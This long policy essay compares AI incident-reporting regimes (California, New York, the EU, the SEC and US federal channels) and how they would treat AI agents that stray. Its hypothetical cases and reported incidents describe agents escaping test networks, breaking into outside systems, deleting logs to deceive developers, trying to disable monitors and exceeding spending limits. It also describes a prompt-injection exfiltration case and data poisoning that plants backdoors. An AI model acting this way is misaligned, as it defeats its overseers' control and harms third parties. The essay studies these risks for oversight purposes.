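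*গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, Prothom Alo's Bengali summary of later reporting by The Information, describes an effort by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint AI safety body. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and could start work at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards and help developers check models before release. The companies had not decided whether it would run tests itself. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible chief executives.

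Such a body could make shared information more useful by setting common definitions and tests. If two developers define a successful jailbreak differently, neither can tell from the other's figures whose model is safer. A common test would also let a company state a result without revealing its prompts. The body might also ask members to show that they had passed on serious findings, which the Forum's agreement doesn't appear to require.

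The developers' body probably could not compel companies to do anything. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested in July that an American standards body might resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Authority can fine brokers and expel them from the business because the law requires most of them to belong and a government agency oversees it. The developers' body would be independent of government, so a company that disliked its findings could leave and keep selling its models.

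## Reports that AI developers must make to governments

Developers must comply with reporting laws, whereas membership of an industry body is voluntary. California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union has a similar requirement that covers more kinds of harm. A US securities rule also requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents, whether or not AI caused them. Most of these duties apply only after someone has been harmed, so a developer that stops an escaping AI agent before it causes harm often does not have to report the incident.

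### Four sets of rules

The state columns in the table follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul asked for the rewrite to bring RAISE closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements.

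| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) | US securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 calculations | Companies with publicly traded shares |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors |
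| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services (24-hour warnings go to the police or another suitable authority) | An office in the Department of Financial Services (24-hour warnings as in California) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the public |
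| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, but other agencies may see it | Same as California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | None, though the US attorney general can delay publication for security reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on the case |
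| What others learn | Yearly anonymised report to the legislature and governor from 2027 | Similar yearly report from 2028 | No routine sharing with industry | Investors learn the nature and likely impact, rarely the technical cause |

Both state laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". Harm is catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a specific way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

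Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if no one was harmed. They must report it if the model deceived them to get around their controls or monitoring, the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

These definitions leave out some serious events. If a foreign government copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. By then the thieves might have been using the model for months.

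In California, every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue of more than $500 million can be fined for not reporting them. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it earned that much. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, compared with up to $300 million in the EU.

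The securities rule, by contrast, protects shareholders, so an incident that endangered the public but did not affect the company's finances might not have to be reported. The rule already covers Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, according to a photo caption in Hoefer's article, and would come under the rule once its shares were public.

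### What federal law does not require

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deception by their models before these cause concrete harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, points out that a company may therefore have no clear duty to disclose what it finds in testing. In October the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but Congress had not required this by law.

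Other laws apply to particular consequences. All 50 states require companies to notify people if a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and federal laws add duties for some health and finance companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about the safety of its AI. This gives developers a reason not to lie about dangerous test results, but it doesn't create a general duty to report them.

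Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that compulsory incident reporting to Congress might attract large majorities in both parties after the November 2026 election. He is less sure of this than of support for measures such as better security against theft. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

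### An agent that strays and does no damage

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent by asking it to attack a practice network. The agent finds an unintended route to the internet, guesses a password at an unrelated software company and reads a few files. The developer notices the next morning and stops the agent, which has not changed anything or hurt anyone.

**California** would probably not require a report, because the developer's loss of control over the agent for a night caused no death or injury. The software company could report the break-in itself, since the state accepts reports from the public, but the event would have to meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and officials may decide not to review public reports.

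**New York** would reach the same result, because it uses the same definition. Its shorter deadline makes no difference when nothing is reportable.

It is harder to predict whether **the EU** would require a report. An intrusion that does no lasting damage might not count as one of the harms listed in the Act. But the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. A developer that follows the Code would probably have to report the intrusion unless it judged the breach minor.

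If the model was not yet on the market, the developer could argue that the Act did not apply, because it exempts testing before release. But under the Act's preamble, developers should report serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and a developer that has not signed it can more easily dispute what the Act requires.

**The securities rule** would probably not require the developer to report, even if it were a listed company, because the agent broke into someone else's system. The software company would have to consider whether its investors would care about the intrusion. They are unlikely to care about a few unaltered files, although the company might have to notify customers if the files contained their personal data.

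Small changes to the story can alter the result.

| If this also happened | California and New York | EU | Securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted logs to hide its actions from the developer | Possibly, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Probably, as before | Probably not |
| The agent entered a hospital's system and a patient was seriously injured | Yes, if the event counts as a loss of control, which neither law defines | Yes | Only if a listed company was affected and the incident was material |
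| The break-in caused $200 million in damage but no injuries | Probably not, because catastrophic damage starts above $1 billion | Yes, as serious harm to property | Probably, if the victim was a listed company |

These events could all have the same cause, such as a flaw in the developer's test environment that lets an agent reach outside systems. Under the state laws, whether the developer must report an event depends mainly on what the agent happened to find in those systems.

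### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues in a September 2026 brief that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to make other companies' systems safer. The EU receives some reports that California does not, but it does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons. GovAI makes seven recommendations to fill these gaps. The reasons in the table draw on its findings and the texts of the laws.

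| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | An agent that almost escapes can reveal the same flaw as one that succeeds |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | Agents have broken out of test environments into other companies' systems |
| Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses | Voluntary investigations were useful, but their limited scope left important questions open |
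| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | A victim may see an intrusion without knowing which developer to contact |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Nobody can reconstruct an agent's actions from logs that no longer exist |
| Pilot safe harbours | A company that expects punishment may report late or leave out the most useful details |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons | A report alone does not prevent the same failure elsewhere |

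The second recommendation would change less in California and New York than it appears to, because their laws already cover internal use and the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved it. The requirement for injury or catastrophic harm is a bigger obstacle to reporting, so extending the rules to tests would have little effect unless legislators also lowered that threshold.

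The call to preserve data addresses a clearer gap. Both state laws require a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years, but neither requires it to keep an agent's logs after an incident. Adding this requirement would be a fairly small burden, although the logs may contain customers' private information and would need good protection.

Independent investigations would be more difficult, because investigators would need the legal power to demand evidence and enough technical skill to understand it. They also could not rely on the model's account of what happened. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable method for minimising this problem.

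The last recommendation addresses the lack of follow-through that preceded Three Mile Island. California's reporting form requires developers to state the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer could complete the form correctly without saying how it would prevent another incident.

### Should reporting near misses be compulsory?

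GovAI's first recommendation conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's view that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. Both think near misses can contain useful warnings, but they disagree about whether a government should be able to demand reports of them.

The best argument for requiring developers to report near misses is that nobody outside the companies can tell what voluntary reports omit, since a near miss usually has no victim who could report it. When a developer shares few near misses in a month, governments and rival developers cannot tell whether its AI agents behaved well or its lawyers advised against reporting. Even a large collection of voluntary reports could leave out the most serious events.

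The Forum is concerned that officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. Companies will also interpret a vague definition differently, so a company with twice as many reports as its rival might have worse safeguards or just a more cautious legal department. Engineers might also describe events less frankly, or avoid calling them near misses, if that label started a legal deadline. The Forum's members have an interest in avoiding such a duty, but these concerns are still plausible.

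The number of unimportant reports a duty produces depends heavily on how it defines what must be reported. Suppose one developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 sets off an alarm because an agent tried something outside its permissions. If every alarm had to be reported, that developer would send 36,500 reports a year. In an office with 15 staff, the size proposed in 2024 for a coordinator of capability reports, each person would have to read more than 2,400 of them.

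If the agent got past a barrier meant to contain it in one of every 100 alarms, a duty to report only those events would produce 365 reports a year, or about 24 per person. The numbers are invented, but they show how a compulsory system that would be useless with a broad definition could be manageable with a narrow one.

Current definitions are fairly broad. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as any event that could have caused harm but did not, and notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 is narrower, but careful engineers could still disagree about whether an incident was foreseeable.

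The experience of the nuclear power industry is some evidence against the Forum's fear about candour. American plant owners must report certain conditions that could have stopped safety equipment from working, even if no accident followed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the reports. Plants have continued to exchange information privately through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But the nuclear rules refer to specific safety functions, which are easier to define than an agent's bad behaviour, and the plants do not compete with one another the way AI developers do.

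Case studies cannot establish how often AI companies would report problems without a legal duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* looks for lessons for AI in nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, but a direct test would need data from AI developers. Independent auditors could randomly sample agent logs from several companies, identify the near misses and check how many the companies had shared. A legal duty would add little if the companies had shared nearly all the serious ones, but GovAI's case for such a duty would be much stronger if they had shared only a few.

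A second test would compare what companies share before and after a government introduces a duty to report. If the Forum is right, private warnings will become less frequent or less detailed. The comparison would require figures from before the change, which the Forum does not publish. Officials could also record how many compulsory reports led anyone to change a safeguard.

Until such evidence exists, the most defensible reporting duty would cover cases where an AI agent gets past a technical barrier and enters a system it was not supposed to. These events are serious, fairly easy to recognise and probably rare enough for officials to read every report. Developers could report other incidents voluntarily. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Legislators could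 add a count of less serious near misses to those summaries without creating a new deadline for each one.

New York could probably expand its reporting requirements before California does. Under the New York State Senate's text, the new office may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including information after an incident and plans for sharing. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53. California must review each year which models and developers the law covers, but this review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, so lowering the threshold for such an incident would require another law.

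### Which developers and models to cover

A threshold for reporting incidents has little effect if the rules don't cover the company or model involved. California and New York base coverage on the amount of computing power used to train a model. This is easy to check and spares small companies, but it is a poor measure of what an agent can do once someone gives it passwords and tools. Matias and Zhang would consider how independently a system acts, which tools it has and where people use it.

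Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A criminal could run such a worm on their own equipment, so the model's developer might never see it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting requirements to extend along the supply chain, covering businesses that deploy a model as well as the company that trained it. This would catch more incidents, but many more companies would need to understand the rules.

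### When to report, and how much

A short deadline for reporting incidents helps officials warn others, while a longer one gives engineers time to find the cause. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline and a report only once an incident had definitely occurred, but New York's legislature insisted on 72 hours and a report as soon as there was reasonable belief that one had occurred.

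Suppose an agent disrupts a hospital's system and a patient is seriously injured. On Monday 1 March 2027, the developer's engineers find strong evidence that their agent was responsible, and a week later they confirm it. The developer would have to notify New York by 4 March. Under the Code, it should notify the EU by 16 March, because a reasonable suspicion starts the 15 days. If California counted from the confirmation, its deadline would be 23 March. These dates assume that no one else is at imminent risk. If others were, the state laws would require a warning within 24 hours.

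Both states accept a brief description, which a company can write without knowing why the agent misbehaved. They allow developers to send an amended report later but do not require one, so officials might receive a prompt notice and never learn the cause.

Under the EU's Code, a developer sends a first report of an incident, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure but ten to report a death, perhaps because other infrastructure operators may need to protect themselves immediately.

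### Duplicate reports

The hospital incident could require separate reports to two states and the EU, on top of any notices about patients' data. Each authority would want a slightly different account at a different time, and the engineers answering their questions might still be repairing the system.

California and New York can both let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California would not require copies, which might save the developer some work but leave state officials unaware of the incident.

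Either state could designate even voluntary federal guidance as the standard. A developer that opted to follow the guidance would then break state law if it failed to do so. Before designating the October guidance, officials would have to decide whether it was strict enough, which is doubtful if companies can choose not to report at all.

A common form would remove much of the remaining work, because companies could enter the date, the model and a description once, then add whatever a particular authority needed. Some duplication is useful, however. If both the hospital and the developer report an incident, officials can compare their accounts and may notice something that one left out.

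### Who reads the reports

In California, AI incident reports go to an office that also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. It has experience of emergencies, but understanding an AI agent's logs requires different skills. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, says that how the office sorts the reports will shape the state's management of AI risks for years, and that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the guide's contributors have since joined the office, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which it oversees.

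New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office. This should make the office less dependent on the state's yearly budget, and the charge can rise as the office's work grows. SB 53 contains no similar charge.

Neither state requires its office to warn other developers. Officials may pass reports to other parts of government, but the laws give rivals no quick way to learn that their own agents might have the same flaw. If a developer reported an incident in January 2027, its competitors might not read about it until January 2028, in a yearly summary that might have to leave out most of the details to keep the company anonymous.

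California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists few incidents or none, that will be weak evidence that developers' agents behaved safely in 2026, because even the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold.

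## Voluntary exchange between developers and governments

Developers also give governments information that no law requires them to share. American companies can report attacks on their AI systems to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and some let government scientists test new models before release. Since October 2026 the White House has pressed companies to disclose incidents immediately. The table lists the main American channels, including two that were still in preparation when officials last described them.

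| Channel | What companies provide | Who sees it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | Reports of attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them | CISA, then other agencies and partner companies | Warnings and advice on defence |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Information about AI security threats | Members and federal agencies | Other members' warnings, perhaps government intelligence |
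| Testing before release | Access to a model, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Government evaluators | Test results and suggested fixes |
| Reports under the October 2026 guidance | Control incidents and near misses | The government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency | Better guidance, if the agencies learn from the reports |
| White House reporting system (planned) | Early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Federal officials | Not yet clear |

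### Reporting an attack to CISA

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security, written for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group in which the agency works with technology companies and foreign governments. The playbook is based on two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to attacks on AI systems. CISA says the playbook explains how partners can share information voluntarily, what protections apply and what the agency does with a report.

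Suppose an attacker hides instructions in web pages, and an AI assistant that reads those pages sends its user's files to the attacker's server. The assistant's developer could tell CISA how the attack works, which versions are vulnerable and which server received the files. CISA would compare this with other reports and warn partners whose assistants might have the same weakness.

CISA designed this process for cybersecurity. It suits the hidden instructions well, because there is an attacker to look for and a server to block. It suits other cases less well, such as an agent that sends the files away without anyone telling it to, or a model that turns out to be good at designing viruses.

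A reporting channel also needs someone to receive and respond to reports, and CISA has had trouble with that. In 2026 a researcher at GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked passwords, found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered. The researcher also tried a CISA website meant for reporting flaws in other organisations' products, but the agency learned of the leak only on 15 May, when a journalist asked about it. CISA admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined", according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026).

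In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software makers to keep such reports separate from customer support and to acknowledge them within two or three business days. A large AI developer probably has a contact at CISA it can phone, but a school whose network an AI agent has entered probably does not, so the school depends more on a clear public channel.

### The AI-ISAC and its critics

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. A developer that caught criminals building malware with its model could tell the AI-ISAC, and federal agencies could then alert hospitals and power companies.

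In February 2026, agencies were still circulating a draft plan for an AI information-sharing centre. CISA's Nick Andersen said officials were considering several options and he knew of no completion date. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups and had to decide how much government and industry should each lead, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen hoped that, if the centre was well designed, industry would not need to create "a separate, parallel group" later.

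Other initiatives have since moved faster than the AI-ISAC, which had not publicly launched by early December. The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed SAFE, three leading developers have discussed a standards body, and the Treasury has its own clearinghouse for software flaws. Further delay will make it harder to show what the centre adds.

IT-ISAC opposes a new centre and argues that the government can already share its intelligence on AI threats with existing ISACs, because trusted procedures for sensitive material are in place. The delay has strengthened this argument. For example, an agency that knows criminals are using AI to attack banks can tell the banks' ISAC immediately. IT-ISAC's members also discuss AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups.

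*AI Integrity* proposes a different kind of centre, where members would share information about both ordinary hacking and attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect training data, so that the model learns a hidden behaviour from them. The members would be five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four data centre operators and four national security agencies.

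The attacker may not need many documents. *AI Integrity* cites Anthropic researchers who found that 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Several developers may collect the same public web pages. If one of them finds the poisoned documents, it can send the others a list so they can remove those documents before their next training run. The list would be of no use to a bank's security team. An intelligence agency might know who planted the documents, which the developers could rarely work out for themselves.

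This proposal largely answers IT-ISAC's objection, because a small centre for attacks on the models themselves would not duplicate the work of existing ISACs.

The legal part of the proposal is weaker. *AI Integrity* notes that antitrust protections for sharing cyber threats may not cover data poisoning, and proposes that the Department of Homeland Security create a safe harbour. The department could promise not to treat such reports as commercially sensitive, but probably only Congress could rule out antitrust cases by states and private companies. Developers would also hesitate to explain how the documents got past their filters, because the way a company selects its training data is a valuable secret. They could avoid revealing it by sharing only the documents' addresses.

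### Testing models before release

The US government can learn about a model directly by testing it. A centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does most of this testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

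In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company before release. These arrangements do not let the institutes demand access or stop a company from releasing a model they are concerned about.

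The company gives the evaluators access and may switch off some safeguards. For example, the evaluators try to get the model to break into computers or help with biological weapons. They then send the company their results and suggest fixes.

The most concrete evidence that companies benefit dates from September 2025. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that British and American testers had found a jailbreak so general that the company redesigned part of its safeguards.

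In both cases a government gave the company specific information in return that it could use immediately. But the companies chose which examples to publish. CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the flaws only after its release. Evaluators who get a model a week before launch may have too little time to find a serious problem, and the company may be reluctant to postpone the launch if they do find one.

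Government evaluators can also test the same jailbreak on several companies' models, which no single developer can do. If it works on three of them, all three companies need to know. Whether the evaluators can tell them depends on the confidentiality promised to the company in whose model they found the problem. Thurnherr's scheme for sorting information by trust would restrict results from unreleased models to a very small group. An institute could still describe the technique to other developers without saying where it was discovered, if its agreements allowed this.

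### What counts as a control incident

Evaluators have access to a model for a few weeks at most, while its developer may run agents every day. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) because a presidential order requires the term in official documents.

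*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition counts only limits that the operator imposed to define the task or to keep humans in control. An incident need not hurt anyone or reach another organisation, so the definition covers many events that California and New York leave out. Near misses, which only risked becoming control incidents, are a separate category.

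The table applies these definitions to invented cases. The agencies have not ruled on any of them.

| What happened | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| An agent testing a practice network gets onto the internet and reads another company's files | Yes |
| A purchasing agent spends $40,000 after its operator set a limit of $5,000 | Yes, although nobody hacked anything |
| An agent tries to switch off the software that monitors it but lacks permission | Probably a near miss |
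| An agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, and sends out customer records | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| An agent deletes the folder its operator told it to delete, which turns out to be the wrong one | No, because the operator instructed it |

The agencies treat the agent in the fourth case as instructed because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. They apply the same rule to a model if someone planted a backdoor in it. They also contrast the new definition of a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with that of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target.

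This separation is useful because the two problems need different investigations. When an attacker hijacks an agent, investigators look for the attacker and close the way in, whereas when an agent strays from its task on its own, they examine its training, its instructions and the safeguards around it. If officials counted both as control incidents, a rise in hacking could be mistaken for a change in how agents behave.

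On the first day, however, engineers may know only that an agent sent files to an unknown server. They might need weeks to find hidden instructions or rule them out, and other developers should not have to wait that long for a warning. Even if a stranger's instructions did cause the transfer, the developer still needs to fix the weakness that led the agent to follow them.

The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* calls the exclusion a blind spot. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the actions reached an outside party, and none of those victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not mainly for them. The article was written by a co-founder of Mitiga, which sells security services to potential victims,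 but its point about the audience is fair. The exclusion matters less because a victim can still report a hijacked agent to CISA as an ordinary cyberattack.

### Whom the developer should tell

The last three practices concern reporting. Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and enters a software company's network through a cloud company's server. The developer should notify the cloud company as well as the software company. National Law Review adds that the developer should share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the break-in. The software company would then learn what the agent was trying to do, which it could not tell from its own logs.

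The developer should also meet any legal duty to inform the government. After that, the agencies want it to voluntarily report the incident, and any near misses, to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. CISA's general reporting form, which the agency updated in November, covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A company could describe the break-in well on that form but would have trouble explaining why its agent attempted it.

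Finally, the developer should tell the public what happened as early as feasible, "where appropriate" (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). This wording, like the exceptions in the SAFE draft, makes publication easy to delay.

Two less prominent recommendations could make these reports more useful. Developers should give outsiders a channel for reporting what an agent has done to them, so that victims do not have to send repeated emails and then contact a journalist. Developers should also have people verify the key facts and cross-check them using models from a different family, rather than rely on the agent's own account.

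The guidance does not fill the gaps in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, so a company that reports directly to CAISSI or the NSA may have no protection from lawsuits. National Law Review suggests that lawyers direct some investigations so that the company can keep the results out of court. A company may then be more willing to investigate thoroughly, but the same lawyers would decide how much of the explanation to give CAISSI.

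### NIST's workshop and planned community

NIST collected advice from a wider group at a workshop on 14 May 2026, which more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November.

Participants explained why ordinary incident response works badly for AI agents. A security team can disconnect an employee's infected laptop, but an agent may hold passwords to a dozen services, so disconnecting one computer still leaves it with access to other services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened, because a model can respond differently to the same situation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted common formats for reports and contracts that state when a supplier must notify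 its customers.

Investigators need an AI agent's prompts, outputs and record of actions, but these records may contain patients' names or a customer's business plans. A company that deletes them quickly protects privacy but makes incidents harder to investigate.

NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cyberattacks involving AI, and a second might cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST will also study what AI incident reports should contain and set up a "Community of Interest" in which organisations exchange lessons and rehearse incidents. Separately, Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium brings together organisations that build or test capable agents. MeriTalk notes that the plans have no deadlines.

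Companies would share their experience with this community and receive guidance in return. That could be valuable over several years, especially for businesses that use agents but have never investigated an incident. It would do little for a developer that needs a warning immediately. The report was published nearly six months after the workshop, and most of the agent incidents that made the news in 2026 became public during that period.

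### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In mid-October, the force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

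The leaders cited no law requiring companies to notify the government immediately and no penalty for waiting. According to a White House account, the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control over models.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is responsible for building a reporting system for AI developers, intended to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Companies can already send overlapping information to CISA, CAISI and the NSA, so Michael will have to decide whether his system replaces these channels, connects them or becomes a fourth.

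The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which are due by 12 February 2027 if counted from the adoption of its charter. Compulsory reporting is one of the options it is considering. As an example of why, Clayton cited the 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department, according to MeriTalk (2026). He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again.

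The administration has tried to turn the White House accord of 29 September into specific tasks. The accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". On 3 December, officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) and agreed on the dates in the table, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies should have done |
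|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how they will check that models do not enter computer systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord |

The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. The four tasks include no deadline for telling the government about an incident. An auditor could discover incidents that a company had missed or played down, but officials would learn of them only if the auditor or the company reported them. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop advanced models, did not sign.

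### When is a request still voluntary?

A company that ignored the Force's demand would break no law that its leaders have identified, but it might still feel that it had no choice. If officials ask a developer for a full account of a near miss it found, how voluntary the request is depends on what happens to the developer if it declines.

| What officials do | Was the request voluntary? |
|---|---|
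| Ask again and accept the answer | Yes |
| Criticise the company in public | Mostly, though refusing damages its reputation |
| Refuse to buy its models because the contract requires incident reports | Partly, since the company can choose not to sell to the government |
| Hint that an unrelated permit may take longer | No, even though no law required the report |
| Fine the company under a reporting law | No |

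Purchasing is probably the government's strongest legitimate means of putting pressure on developers. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The requirement would bind only companies that want the Pentagon's business, but a developer that had built its plans around such contracts would find it hard to give them up.

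Nothing in the 2015 Act allows a federal agency to apply this kind of pressure, whether by demanding information from a company or by making a contract depend on the company's supplying threat indicators. Agencies keep the powers they have under other laws, and most near misses are probably not threat indicators anyway. Still, the Act shows that Congress thought sharing would work better if companies could refuse.

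Guidance can also become harder to refuse even if no official threatens developers. National Law Review predicts that courts will use the October practices as a benchmark for what a reasonable developer does, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. A customer could then insist on prompt notice of control incidents. If a company falsely claimed in public to follow the practices, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of deceiving customers.

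A company that voluntarily gives an agency its lawyers' analysis also often loses the right to withhold that analysis from people who sue it. It usually keeps that right if the law compels the disclosure. The 2015 Act makes an exception for threat indicators, but for everything else, a lawyer might prefer that the agency order the disclosure rather than request it.

The best argument for informal pressure is that it is fast. Congress passed its cyber incident reporting law in March 2022, and companies still do not have to comply with it, whereas Clayton could tell Anthropic what to do in a single conversation.

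But pressure without a law combines some disadvantages of voluntary and mandatory reporting. The company fears punishment, so its lawyers will check every sentence, yet nobody has told it exactly what to report, by when or with what protection. A law could settle those questions, and it would apply equally to all companies regardless of their relations with the White House.

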